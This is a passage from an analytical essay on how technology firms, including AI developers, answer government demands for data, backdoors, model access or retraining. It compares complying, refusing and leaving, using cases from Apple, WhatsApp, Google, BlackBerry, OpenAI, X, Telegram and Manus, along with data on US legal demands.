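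In September the Home Office issued a second notice. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* reported that it covered only British citizens' backups, though other accounts refer to British users, which is a different group. It was unclear how Apple would tell a British citizen in New York from an American in London. Senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind the order. The American government had objected most strongly to the risk to Americans, and it seems to have lost interest once the notice no longer covered them.

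The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple disputes whether the Act can be used at all to regulate the security services a company offers. It also questions whether the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires.

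On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that saying so would harm national security. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court has publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The notice's contents remain secret, and the judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

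In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) judges that Apple appears to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing ADP. That seems right for new British customers, whose backups Apple can now decrypt under a warrant. It cannot be right for the first notice, which applied worldwide. It also doesn't describe Britons who turned on ADP before February 2025, because Apple cannot switch it off for them. Apple says they will have to do so themselves to keep their accounts, but by November 2026 it had not set a deadline.

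Apple got better terms than the first notice demanded. Nobody is known to have built a backdoor, and customers in other countries can still use ADP. The Home Office got part of what it wanted, and British customers lost ADP's protection. The police may have gained less than those customers lost, because anyone determined to hide a backup had alternatives. EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that WhatsApp and Samsung also offered end-to-end encrypted backups in Britain.

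The government disagrees. Its spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." On this account, Apple changed the arrangement by introducing ADP in 2022. The argument has some merit, since a judge can authorise a search of a house, and the police could get iCloud backups with a warrant before customers were able to lock Apple out. But the state had never guaranteed itself that ability by forbidding people to keep their own keys, and ADP also protects customers from anyone who breaks into Apple's data centres. Apple's second claim may settle which description is right in law.

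The British case is better evidence than the American one that a state can order a new design when the old one blocks its demands. Parliament had given ministers that power in advance, and in 2024 it extended the power's reach over foreign companies. The first notice was narrowed mainly because of pressure from another government, so a firm without a powerful home state might have got worse terms.

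### WhatsApp and India

Rule 4(2) of India's 2021 information technology rules requires large messaging services, including WhatsApp, to be able to identify the first person in India who sent a particular message, when a court or the government orders it. The rule does not require them to hand over the contents of other messages. But WhatsApp cannot know in advance which message officials will ask about, so it would have to keep some traceable record of every message.

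WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court that year. It asked the court to declare the rule unconstitutional and to protect the company from criminal liability for not complying, according to Supreme Today's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules* (2024). At a hearing in April 2024, its lawyer said that no other country had such a rule and that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

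*Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in August 2026. The two sides were still fighting over the rule in early December. By the standard used here, more than five years of delay is a success for WhatsApp, since it is not known to have built the tracing system. How much of this is due to encryption is unclear. A slow court may explain as much, and blocking the app would affect its more than 500 million Indian users.

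Indian officials have also made a demand that encryption does not prevent WhatsApp from meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026) describes new rules under which the app must stop working when a user takes the SIM card out of the phone. This would not reveal who first sent a message, but it would tie each working account to a SIM card, and people in India have to show identification to get one. WhatsApp proposed applying the restriction only to high-risk users. Kanchwala's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* (2026) reports that the government rejected this and gave the company until 31 December to comply. WhatsApp can object that the rule is burdensome or unwise, but it can hardly claim that it cannot check for a SIM card.

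### Why AI developers can seldom say they are unable

WhatsApp's servers can deliver a message without reading it, but a language model running on the developer's servers needs a prompt in readable form to answer it. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data while it stays encrypted, though these methods are far too slow for a frontier model. A developer could offer something close to end-to-end encryption by putting the whole model on the user's phone, but the largest models do not fit.

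A developer can instead process prompts on servers that its own staff cannot inspect and that delete everything after sending the answer. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The developer would then have little to hand over under a later warrant, much as Proton VPN has no connection logs to hand over. But the developer would also find it harder to identify people misusing its model, which is why Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 conversations for thirty days. A government that wants more oversight may also object to a design that leaves nobody able to investigate misuse.

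None of this would help against a demand for access to a model. A developer that sells access can give officials an account, and its engineers can usually provide a version with some of the filters off. The developer also has the weights, since it could not run or improve the model without them. It can store them so that no single employee can copy them, which protects well against theft, but its executives can still authorise a transfer. It can therefore argue that handing over the weights is dangerous or unlawful, but it cannot claim to be unable to do so.

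Inability can also make a demand more harmful to the firm. In June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and it switched off its two newest models for everyone. Apple may have a similar difficulty with a notice that covers only British users. If only the user can decrypt a message, the firm cannot give it to police in readable form. But a firm told to keep a product from certain people can obey without identifying them, by withdrawing it from everyone. It then loses more customers than the demand required, and the government gets at least as much as it asked for.

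### After a developer publishes the weights

Publishing a model's weights (open-weight release) comes closer to making compliance impossible, because nobody can recall the copies. If a government orders the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can delete its own copy, ask hosting sites to do the same and stop supporting it, but it usually does not know who else has the file. The government can still punish people for using the model, but it has to find them first, and many may be abroad.

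An old precedent is PGP, a free program for encrypting email that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. It soon spread abroad, and the US government, which treated strong encryption as a munition, investigated him for about three years over its export. It closed the case in 1996 without charges. Prosecuting him would not have got back the copies that people all over the world had by then. The investigation was still a serious matter for him, and a developer that publishes a model's weights could likewise face punishment for a release it can no longer undo.

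Publishing a model's weights protects the developer from only some government demands, and it can also block safety measures. If officials discover a dangerous ability in a published model and order a new safeguard, the developer can add it to the next version, but anyone can keep using the old one. A government that wants fewer safeguards can download the model and retrain it without asking the developer, even if the licence forbids this. So a developer that publishes its weights cannot be forced to recall them later, but it also gives up most of its power to refuse.

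The firm also remains subject to control over its next model. Even if a state cannot recall one release, it can forbid the next one before anyone downloads it. This gives cautious officials a reason to intervene early, when they know least about what the model can do.

### Whether an order to retrain resembles the order to Apple

An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests would resemble Judge Pym's order, whatever statute the government relied on. The developer's engineers would have to make something that the developer thinks should not exist. Officials could not easily make it without them, because the developer has the weights, just as Apple has the key that signs iPhone software. The developer would probably use Apple's argument about compelled speech. It could also argue that a model without refusals, once made, would be useful to many agencies and dangerous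 if stolen.

An AI firm's argument about burden would be weaker than Apple's. Apple said it had never written software to defeat its own protections, whereas AI developers routinely retrain their models and have built variants that refuse less, including models that Anthropic announced for US national security agencies in 2025. Training away a refusal is often much easier than training the original model, though it may unintentionally change the model's behaviour in other ways.

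Developers may already have a model without the usual refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested such versions to find out what their models could do if someone removed the safeguards. This is sensible safety practice, because a model's refusal to answer a question about weapons does not show whether it could answer. But a government that learned of such a version could ask for access to it instead of ordering the developer to retrain a model. The developer would then be closer to Apple's position in the Brooklyn case, where Apple could extract the data and had to rely on a judge to rule that it did not have to.

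## Whether leaving a country, or threatening to, works

### Three costs to compare

A firm that is able to comply with a demand can comply, refuse and stay in the country, or leave. Its choice should depend on what each of these would cost:

- Complying costs C, which includes the engineering work and any customers who go elsewhere because of it.
- Refusing and staying costs p × S on average, where S is the size of the sanction and p is the probability that the state imposes it.
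- Leaving costs X, the profit the firm would have made in the country.

A firm that cares only about money picks whichever of the three options costs least. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and makes €2 billion a year in profit in one country. The law there caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, the percentage in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, so the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If the firm sees a 20% chance of that fine, refusing costs it 0.2 × €1.2 billion, or €240 million, on average. It will therefore comply with a demand that costs €100 million but refuse one that costs €500 million. Now suppose the state instead threatens to shut the firm out of the market for a year, and the firm puts the chance of this at 30%. Refusing then costs 0.3 × €2 billion, or €600 million, on average, so the firm complies even with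 the €500 million demand.

Leaving for a year costs €2 billion, so it is never the cheapest choice here. If the state can only shut the firm out, the firm loses nothing by refusing and waiting to see whether the state does so. It has a reason to leave first only when the state could do more damage than losing the market would, for example by arresting staff or seizing other property. A firm facing a fine can believably threaten to refuse the €500 million demand, but a threat to leave wouldn't be believable, because leaving would cost four times as much as complying.

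X is also larger than one year's profit suggests. Chander points out that a firm that leaves a country loses data it could have used to train AI systems, and must spread its costs over fewer customers. Having fewer customers matters a good deal to a frontier developer, because training a model costs the same however many countries it is sold in.

The state also loses when a service disappears, because users complain and businesses have to find a replacement. The more a state would lose, the less likely it is to carry out a ban, so p is lower for a firm whose service is hard to replace.

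A concession may also set a precedent. If meeting the €100 million demand would prompt other governments to make the same demand, at an expected further cost of €200 million, the expected cost of complying is €300 million and the firm should risk the fine. States also consider precedent, because a state that backs down can expect more resistance from the next firm.

Nobody outside a firm knows these figures, so almost any decision can be explained afterwards by assuming that C was high or low. The comparison is more useful when a state changes the sanction but not the demand, as Brazil did in 2024. C then stays roughly the same, so a change in the firm's behaviour probably comes from p or S. The other well-known disputes give weaker evidence.

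| Case | Demand | Threat | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in China, 2010 | Censor search results | Google might close its Chinese site and offices | Ten weeks of talks | China conceded nothing, and Google moved its search engine to Hong Kong |
| BlackBerry in India, from 2008 | Give security agencies access to messages and email | India would block the services | About five years | Agencies got access to consumer messages but not to the contents of corporate email |
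| BlackBerry in the United Arab Emirates, 2010 | Bring the services into line with local rules | The Emirates would block the services | Ten weeks | The Emirates withdrew the threat on undisclosed terms |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data until OpenAI dealt with privacy problems | A fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Four weeks offline | OpenAI made changes and returned |
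| X in Brazil, 2024 | Block certain accounts and name a legal representative | Fines, arrest and a nationwide block | Over five weeks offline | X met both demands and paid its fines |
| Telegram in France, 2024 | Answer police requests and act against crime on the app | Prison for its founder | One month from arrest to new policy | Telegram gave police far more data |

### Google and Apple in China

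Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had attacked it and that it would no longer censor its Chinese search engine. *In case you live under a rock* (Slatkin, 2010) quotes the company's warning that ending censorship might mean closing the site "and potentially our offices in China". Google then spent ten weeks in talks with the government. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), officials were "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. On 22 March Google began sending Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

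The threat failed because China had little to lose. Baidu, a Chinese search engine that accepted censorship, already had more users than Google. The threat was believable, though, because leaving was fairly cheap for Google. JPMorgan had estimated that Google would make about $600 million in China that year, roughly 2.5% of its worldwide revenue in 2009.

Google left China only partly, keeping engineers and a sales team there. It stressed that executives in the United States had made the decision and that no employee in China should be held responsible. Its remaining staff and business still gave Chinese officials leverage. That summer Google replaced the automatic redirection with a link that users had to click, and the government renewed its licence.

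Google's share of Chinese searches fell from 36% in August 2009 to under 2% in late 2013. The company later built Dragonfly, a prototype of a censored search engine for China, and abandoned it in 2019 after the press and its own employees objected. When it built Dragonfly, Google evidently expected more profit from China than it had been willing to give up in 2010.

Apple had much more to lose in China. In 2018 it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data and the encryption keys to a data centre in China that a state-owned company operates. Chinese police had needed to go through the American legal system to get this data, but now they could use Chinese law. The next year Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that showed protesters in Hong Kong where the police were. Just Security put China's share of Apple's worldwide revenue at 17%. Apple also relied on Chinese factories to assemble most of its iPhones,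 so leaving could have caused a shortage of iPhones worldwide.

The difference in X is enough to explain why Google left and Apple stayed, but the two companies also had different histories. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who spent his early childhood in the Soviet Union, reportedly pushed hardest to stop censoring. His convictions can't fully explain the decision, because Google had censored its results for four years before the hackers attacked.

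### BlackBerry in India and the Gulf

The Indian government threatened to end BlackBerry service in the country, while Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian company that made the phones, wanted to stay. India first asked RIM for access in 2008, according to The Next Web (2013). In August 2010 officials gave RIM until the end of the month to let security agencies read encrypted messages and corporate email. On the last Monday of August they suspended the threat for sixty days after RIM made proposals. Associated Press (2010) noted that the contents of those proposals remained unclear. By October RIM had reportedly given the agencies manual access to its messenger service and promised automatic access by the new year, according to AFP's *India extends BlackBerry access deadline* (2010).

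India had about a million BlackBerry users, many of them in business. Tech Wire Asia's *India BlackBerry ban averted for 60 more days* quoted an executive at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers who thought a ban would have been politically difficult and might have caused "a public uproar". Each time officials postponed the ban, RIM had more reason to think they would never impose it. But Nokia, RIM's main competitor in India, had agreed to install a server there for government monitoring. The government would lose less from a ban if BlackBerry customers could switch to a supplier that had already complied.

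The design of RIM's product limited what the company could give up. Firstpost's *India extends BlackBerry deadline on data sharing* reported that RIM told officials it had no master key to corporate email because each corporate customer created its own keys. RIM installed servers in Mumbai for consumer messages, and Governance Now's *BlackBerry finally sets up server in Mumbai* described the government as backing down over corporate email. ITPro's *BlackBerry gives Indian government "lawful" access to user data* reported that the interception system, which was ready by 2013, would identify corporate users without revealing their emails.

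RIM therefore kept the contents of corporate email private and delayed access to the rest for about five years. The delay may have mattered more than it seems, because by 2013, when the agencies had access, many customers had switched from BlackBerry to iPhones and Android phones.

The United Arab Emirates announced in August 2010 that it would suspend BlackBerry email, messaging and web browsing from 11 October. It withdrew the threat a few days before the deadline and said the services now complied with its rules. Neither side published the terms. RIM, the maker of BlackBerry, probably conceded something, but the Emirates also had a reason to settle, since the ban would have applied to foreign executives visiting Dubai.

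### ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and refunded its subscribers there.

In April the Garante listed the changes it required before it would lift the order. OpenAI published more information about its training data, created a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. These changes cost OpenAI little compared with training a model, and it could keep using the models it had already trained. So C was low, while refusing risked a large fine and trouble with other European regulators.

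The Italian government also stood to lose from the block. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the Garante's decision disproportionate, and Italians looked for ways around it. But the Garante is independent of ministers, so their complaints did not oblige it to settle. Such independence makes it harder for a firm to bargain by withdrawing a popular service, because the officials who hear the complaints may not be able to lift the order.

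In December 2024, after OpenAI had returned to Italy, the Garante fined the company €15 million for its earlier conduct. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the fine was almost twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. If that figure is right, a firm that cared only about that period's profits in Italy would have done better to stay away. But OpenAI had good reason to consider later years and the rest of the EU, where its business was growing quickly.

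In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explicitly threatened to leave the EU, telling reporters in London that the company would stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act. European officials reacted angrily, and two days after making the threat he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Few people could have believed that OpenAI would abandon the whole EU over a law that legislators were still negotiating.

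### X in Brazil

Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered the social network X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. In April 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company would defy such orders. Moraes opened an inquiry into Musk and imposed fines, and X continued to resist.

In August, X said Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative in Brazil. It closed its office there but kept the service running, which took its employees out of his reach and let it keep its more than 20 million Brazilian users. Brazilian law requires a company operating in the country to have a legal representative, and Moraes gave X a day to name one. When it did not, he ordered internet providers to block X and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who got around the block with a virtual private network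 (VPN).

Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, which Musk's company SpaceX runs. X had no representative and little money in Brazil, so Moraes treated X and Starlink as one economic group and held Starlink responsible for X's fines. Starlink had different shareholders and had not posted or hosted the disputed content. It told the telecommunications regulator that it would not block X until its accounts were unfrozen, but agreed to block X within days.

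X complied in late September. It blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Moraes let it return on 8 October. His main demand had barely changed since April, but the sanction had grown from fines that X could ignore to the loss of the whole Brazilian market, and there was little doubt left that he would impose it.

The freezing of Starlink's accounts probably mattered less than the block on X. Moraes released the accounts on 13 September, after the state had taken about 18 million reais from the two companies, and X named its representative a week later. But he had shown that when a firm has almost nothing left in the country, a judge can reach it through another company with the same owner. Bluesky, a competing social network, gained more than two million users within days of the block. Brazilians could easily replace at least part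 of what X had provided, which made it easier for the court to wait.

### Telegram and the arrest of Pavel Durov

Telegram, a messaging app based in Dubai, was known for ignoring police requests. French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, when his private jet landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation over crimes people had committed on Telegram and over the company's refusal to give the authorities information. They released him on €5 million bail but barred him from leaving France.

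On 23 September Durov announced that Telegram would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Its published policy had previously mentioned only terrorism suspects. He later said that little had changed and that Telegram had been able to disclose criminals' data in most countries since 2018. This is hard to accept, because Telegram had met 14 requests from the United States in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 by the end of the year.

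Telegram could have given up France, one market among many, without serious harm. But Durov, its founder, could not leave the country, and one of the charges against him carried a sentence of up to ten years. A firm can treat a fine as a business expense, but not its founder's imprisonment. A concession can also spread to other countries. French judges had detained Durov, but the American figures show that police in the United States benefited too.

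### Staff, app stores and network blocks

States have learned from such disputes to make sure they have someone to punish. India's 2021 rules, which require WhatsApp to trace messages, also require large platforms to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and whom prosecutors can charge personally. A firm can avoid this by keeping no staff in a country, as X tried to do. But it then has nobody there to meet officials or sell to businesses, and the state can treat the lack of a representative as an offence in itself.

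Personal liability makes S much larger for the individual than for the firm, and it may make p higher because arresting one employee is easier for the state than banning a popular product. In September 2021 Russian officials threatened to prosecute Google and Apple employees in Russia unless the companies removed a voting app made by supporters of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Both companies removed it on the first day of a parliamentary election.

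The Russian officials also had no need to negotiate with the app's makers, who would certainly have refused. An app store often complies easily because removing one app barely affects its business, while defiance could put its whole business in the country at risk. An app's maker may therefore lose the market without any say in the negotiation. Frontier developers also depend on intermediaries, reaching many customers through phone apps and through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A host state can press any of these companies to stop offering a model.

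Network blocking lets a state remove a service without help from the firm or an app store, but it works less well when the firm keeps changing its internet addresses. When Russia tried to block Telegram in April 2018, Telegram moved its traffic among addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. The regulator blocked millions of those addresses, which disrupted shops, banks and other unrelated services. Most users could still reach the app, and Russia lifted that ban in June 2020. In the meantime, the government had required internet providers to install better filtering equipment, and by August 2025 it could block voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp without blocking text messages. This supports Woods's warning that resistance pushes states to build stronger controls.

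Each time a frontier developer hires local staff or rents a data centre in a country, it gives the host state more to threaten, as with Vernon's mines. For this reason it could keep its staff out of a difficult country, but a company that wants to sell to banks or ministries there can rarely do without local staff.

### Whether a frontier developer could leave its home state

A frontier developer that left its home country would have to move or abandon most of the company, and the government could stop it at several points.

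The first obstacle is computing power. Engineers could copy a model's weights to another country within hours, but the developer would need somewhere to run them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued was in the United States. Developers have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for American data centres, and building replacements abroad would take years. The replacements would also need chips, most of which are designed by American firms. US export law can require a licence even for chips made in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology. A developer that moved to Norway might therefore still need the US government's permission to buy chips.

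Many employees would refuse to move, and American law could restrict the work of those who agreed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make certain advanced chips, and foreign suppliers pulled American staff out of those factories within days. That rule is a precedent for restricting work at a developer in an allied country, though doing so would be a much more hostile step.

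The US government could also still put pressure on the developer's investors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have invested in the leading American developers and supply them with chips or data centres, are all American companies with government contracts. A developer could try to sell itself to a foreign buyer, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such sales and the president can block them. Moving only the legal headquarters would achieve little, since American tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent.

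The home state can also act much faster than a company can relocate. The government could treat the transfer of weights as an export, as the Biden administration's withdrawn rule did, and order the developer to stop. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models offline in an evening with one letter. So X is close to the value of the whole company, and a threat to leave the United States would be a bluff unless the government was about to destroy the company anyway.

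A developer can make smaller threats, such as putting its next data centre or research team abroad. The United States would lose jobs and tax revenue but keep its authority over the company. Employees can also leave without the company. Durov did this in 2014, after a dispute with the Russian government over VK, the social network he had founded. He said he had refused to hand over data about Ukrainian protesters. VK stayed in Russia under owners friendlier to the Kremlin, and Durov built up Telegram from abroad. Researchers who left a frontier developer could take their knowledge with them, but not the models or data centres.

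### Manus and China

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sorting job applications with little supervision. It is much smaller than a frontier developer and builds on models that others have trained, but it did leave its home country. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at a Beijing company developed the first version, and in mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Meta bought it at the end of that month for about $2 billion.

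In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March, Chinese officials summoned two of Manus's founders from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relied on a *Financial Times* report. The foreign ministry said it knew nothing of a ban. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) described the commission's announcement as a one-line statement.

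Although Manus was formally a Singaporean company when an American one bought it, Chinese law lets regulators review foreign investment that reaches a Chinese business "indirectly". Chambers suggests that they treated Manus as one continuous project that had begun in Beijing. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) similarly argues that regulators look at where a company's technology and people came from, regardless of where it is based. The law allows no appeal against such a decision. Singapore's government did not contest it. According to a headline listed in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), the government said that nobody had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

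Meta did not contest the order, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August some of Manus's former investors bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The Chinese company Tencent took over the stake that Benchmark, an American investment firm, had held before the sale, and became the largest shareholder. Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September. Its customers had twelve days to download work that the company had to delete as part of the separation.

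The three costs explain Meta's choice fairly well. Meta got back about what it had paid for Manus, so complying mainly meant losing a product and a team it had owned for a few months. Although China blocks Facebook and Instagram, Chinese companies buy many ads there to reach customers abroad, and Meta's revenue from China was over $18 billion in 2024. Even a small chance of losing that business would have outweighed the value of keeping Manus. Nobody has said publicly that China threatened that business, and the reported ban on two founders leaving the country may have been enough to make Meta comply.

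Manus had almost nothing to move compared with a frontier developer, yet China still undid its sale nine months after the company moved to Singapore. An American developer would have a better chance of challenging its government in court, but it would also leave far more behind for the government to seize or switch off. Beijing had allowed Manus to move and intervened publicly only when an American company bought it. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, distinguished the move from the sale and argued that AI companies could still go abroad. Founders seem to have been less sure, as *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported that other start-ups founded in China responded by scaling back their plans to move.

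## What firms gain by fighting data demands in court

A firm that has the data and cannot leave the country can still ask a judge to cancel or limit the demand. American firms have done this, mostly against their own government, and have usually gained time and sometimes a narrower order. Lasting wins are rarer because Congress can change the law.

### How a data demand reaches a firm

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what American police need before they can make a firm hand over a customer's data. They generally have to show more to get more revealing data. National security agencies have separate powers, chiefly under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a court that meets in secret.

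| Demand | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, without a judge | Names, addresses, payment details |
| Court order for records | A judge, if specific facts suggest that the records matter to an investigation | Logs, such as whom a user wrote to and when |
| Pen register order | A judge, once a prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant | Similar logs, as the user creates them |
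| Search warrant | A judge, if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Messages, photos and files |
| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | Basic details about an account's owner |
| FISA order or directive | The surveillance court, which approves some orders singly and some programmes a year at a time | Contents and logs |

The cheapest way for a firm to object is to message the investigator. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google tries to narrow overly broad requests and sometimes objects to producing any information. If that fails, a firm can ask a judge to quash (cancel) or limit the demand. A firm that loses can usually appeal only after it has disobeyed the order and the judge has held it in contempt of court, which may mean a daily fine.

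Refusing an agency's subpoena is safer because the agency must then ask a judge to enforce it. EFF reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has withdrawn some of its subpoenas after users sued or companies resisted. The agency sent nearly 500 such subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020.

Those users could sue because they knew about the subpoenas. Often a gag order forbids the firm to tell users about a demand, so only the firm can object. Judges issue gag orders in police cases, while the FBI can impose one on a national security letter by certifying that disclosure would be dangerous. The recipient of a FISA order is never allowed to reveal it, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* lists 81,064 US requests in the first half of 2025, 77.3% of which came with a gag order.

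### Yahoo before the surveillance court

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government direct firms to hand over the communications of people it believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to obey the directives it received that November, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, required warrants because the surveillance could also collect Americans' messages. Its lawyers did not see some of the classified documents the government gave the judge.

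Judge Reggie Walton ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, and the court would not suspend the ruling during an appeal. The government then proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week that Yahoo refused to comply. At the minimum rate, the fine would have been about $26 million for the first four weeks and $420 million for the next four. Yahoo's profit for the whole of 2007 was $660 million. The company began complying in May 2008.

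The appeal court upheld the directives in August 2008. It accepted that Yahoo could raise its customers' constitutional rights, but held that foreign intelligence surveillance of this kind did not need a warrant. Yahoo gained about six months of delay and a precedent that providers may argue on their customers' behalf. By then Congress had replaced the temporary law with a longer-lasting one, whose section 702 let the government issue similar directives.

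Hardly anyone outside the case knew that Yahoo had fought data demands in court. The appeal court published a censored ruling in 2009 without the company's name, which became public only in 2013, after Snowden's leaks. Yahoo could not have been trying to impress customers, at least in the short run, so its case is better evidence of a firm resisting on principle than the more famous disputes, in which the firm also got good publicity.

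### Lavabit

Ladar Levison owned and largely ran Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a pen register order to learn whom one Lavabit user was writing to. In 2016 a badly redacted court document revealed that the user was Snowden.

Lavabit protected every customer's connection with the same private key. When Levison did not carry out the order, the government demanded that key, which would have let agents decrypt the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 customers. Levison offered to write software for $2,000 that would collect only the targeted user's data. Prosecutors rejected the offer, partly because he proposed to deliver the data at the end of sixty days and they wanted it in real time.

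Judge Claude Hilton ordered Levison to hand over the key. Levison printed it on eleven pages in type so small that the FBI could hardly read it. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day. Levison gave up a usable copy two days later and shut Lavabit down on 8 August. The shutdown ended his business and left the FBI with no new traffic to read with the key.

In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt ruling without deciding whether the government may demand a key that exposes every customer's data. It held that Levison could not raise his arguments on appeal because he had not properly made them before Judge Hilton. He had gone to an early hearing without a lawyer. A large firm's legal department would be unlikely to make that mistake, and Levison's may have left other providers without a ruling they could have used.

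### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft turned over account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft argued that Congress had not given American warrants force abroad. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could fetch the emails without leaving the United States, so the search would happen there.

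Two judges sided with the government in 2014. Microsoft and the government then agreed on a contempt finding that carried no immediate fine, so the company could appeal without facing a fine like Yahoo's, which doubled every week. In July 2016 the appeals court ruled for Microsoft.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to want this rule. *Cooperation or Resistance?* explained that Microsoft tried to store each customer's data in a nearby data centre, so it could easily tell which emails were abroad. Facebook and Google moved data around the world constantly and would have found the rule much harder to follow. A firm that sells foreign customers local storage also benefits when a court holds that American police cannot reach the data stored there. In February 2017 a judge in Pennsylvania declined to follow the Microsoft ruling and ordered Google to produce emails it stored abroad.

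The government took the Microsoft case to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in February 2018. The next month Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill of more than 2,200 pages, without a separate vote. The Act requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Within days the government had a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

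Microsoft had supported the bill and gained something from it. The Act confirmed that a provider can challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law. It also let the US government make agreements that allow foreign police to send demands directly to American firms. Previously, those firms risked breaking American law if they handed over the contents of messages in response to such demands. In the second half of 2025, Apple received between 2,000 and 2,499 British warrants for content under such an agreement. In the same period, it disclosed content in response to only two British requests for account data made outside the agreement.

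Congress undid Microsoft's victory after twenty months, as Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted. The case could also support Rozenshtein's argument, since Microsoft's refusal made Congress settle a question that prosecutors and judges had been answering with a 1986 statute. But the suit kept emails stored abroad from American police only temporarily. Its practical effect may also be smaller than either side's arguments suggested. Of the 5,587 US demands for consumer data that Microsoft received in the second half of 2025, only 115 were warrants for content stored outside the country.

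Some court challenges have narrowed a demand without changing the law. When Google fought the 2006 subpoena for search records, the judge ordered it to give the government 50,000 web addresses but none of its users' queries. Other challenges achieved very little. Facebook objected to 381 search warrants from Manhattan's district attorney in a disability fraud investigation, and in 2017 New York's highest court held that it had no right to appeal. By then Facebook had handed over the data. Prosecutors charged only 62 of the account holders.

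### Why production rates say little about resistance

The usual statistic for how firms respond to data demands is the production rate, the share of requests after which the firm handed over at least some data. These figures are for July to December 2025:

| Firm | Kind of request | Requests | Data produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | US requests about customer accounts | 16,809 | 91% |
| Microsoft | Worldwide requests about consumers | 27,412 | 66% |
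| OpenAI | Content | 75 | 83% |
| OpenAI | Non-content | 224 | 65% |
| Anthropic | Content | 2 | 100% |
| Anthropic | Non-content | 20 | 35% |

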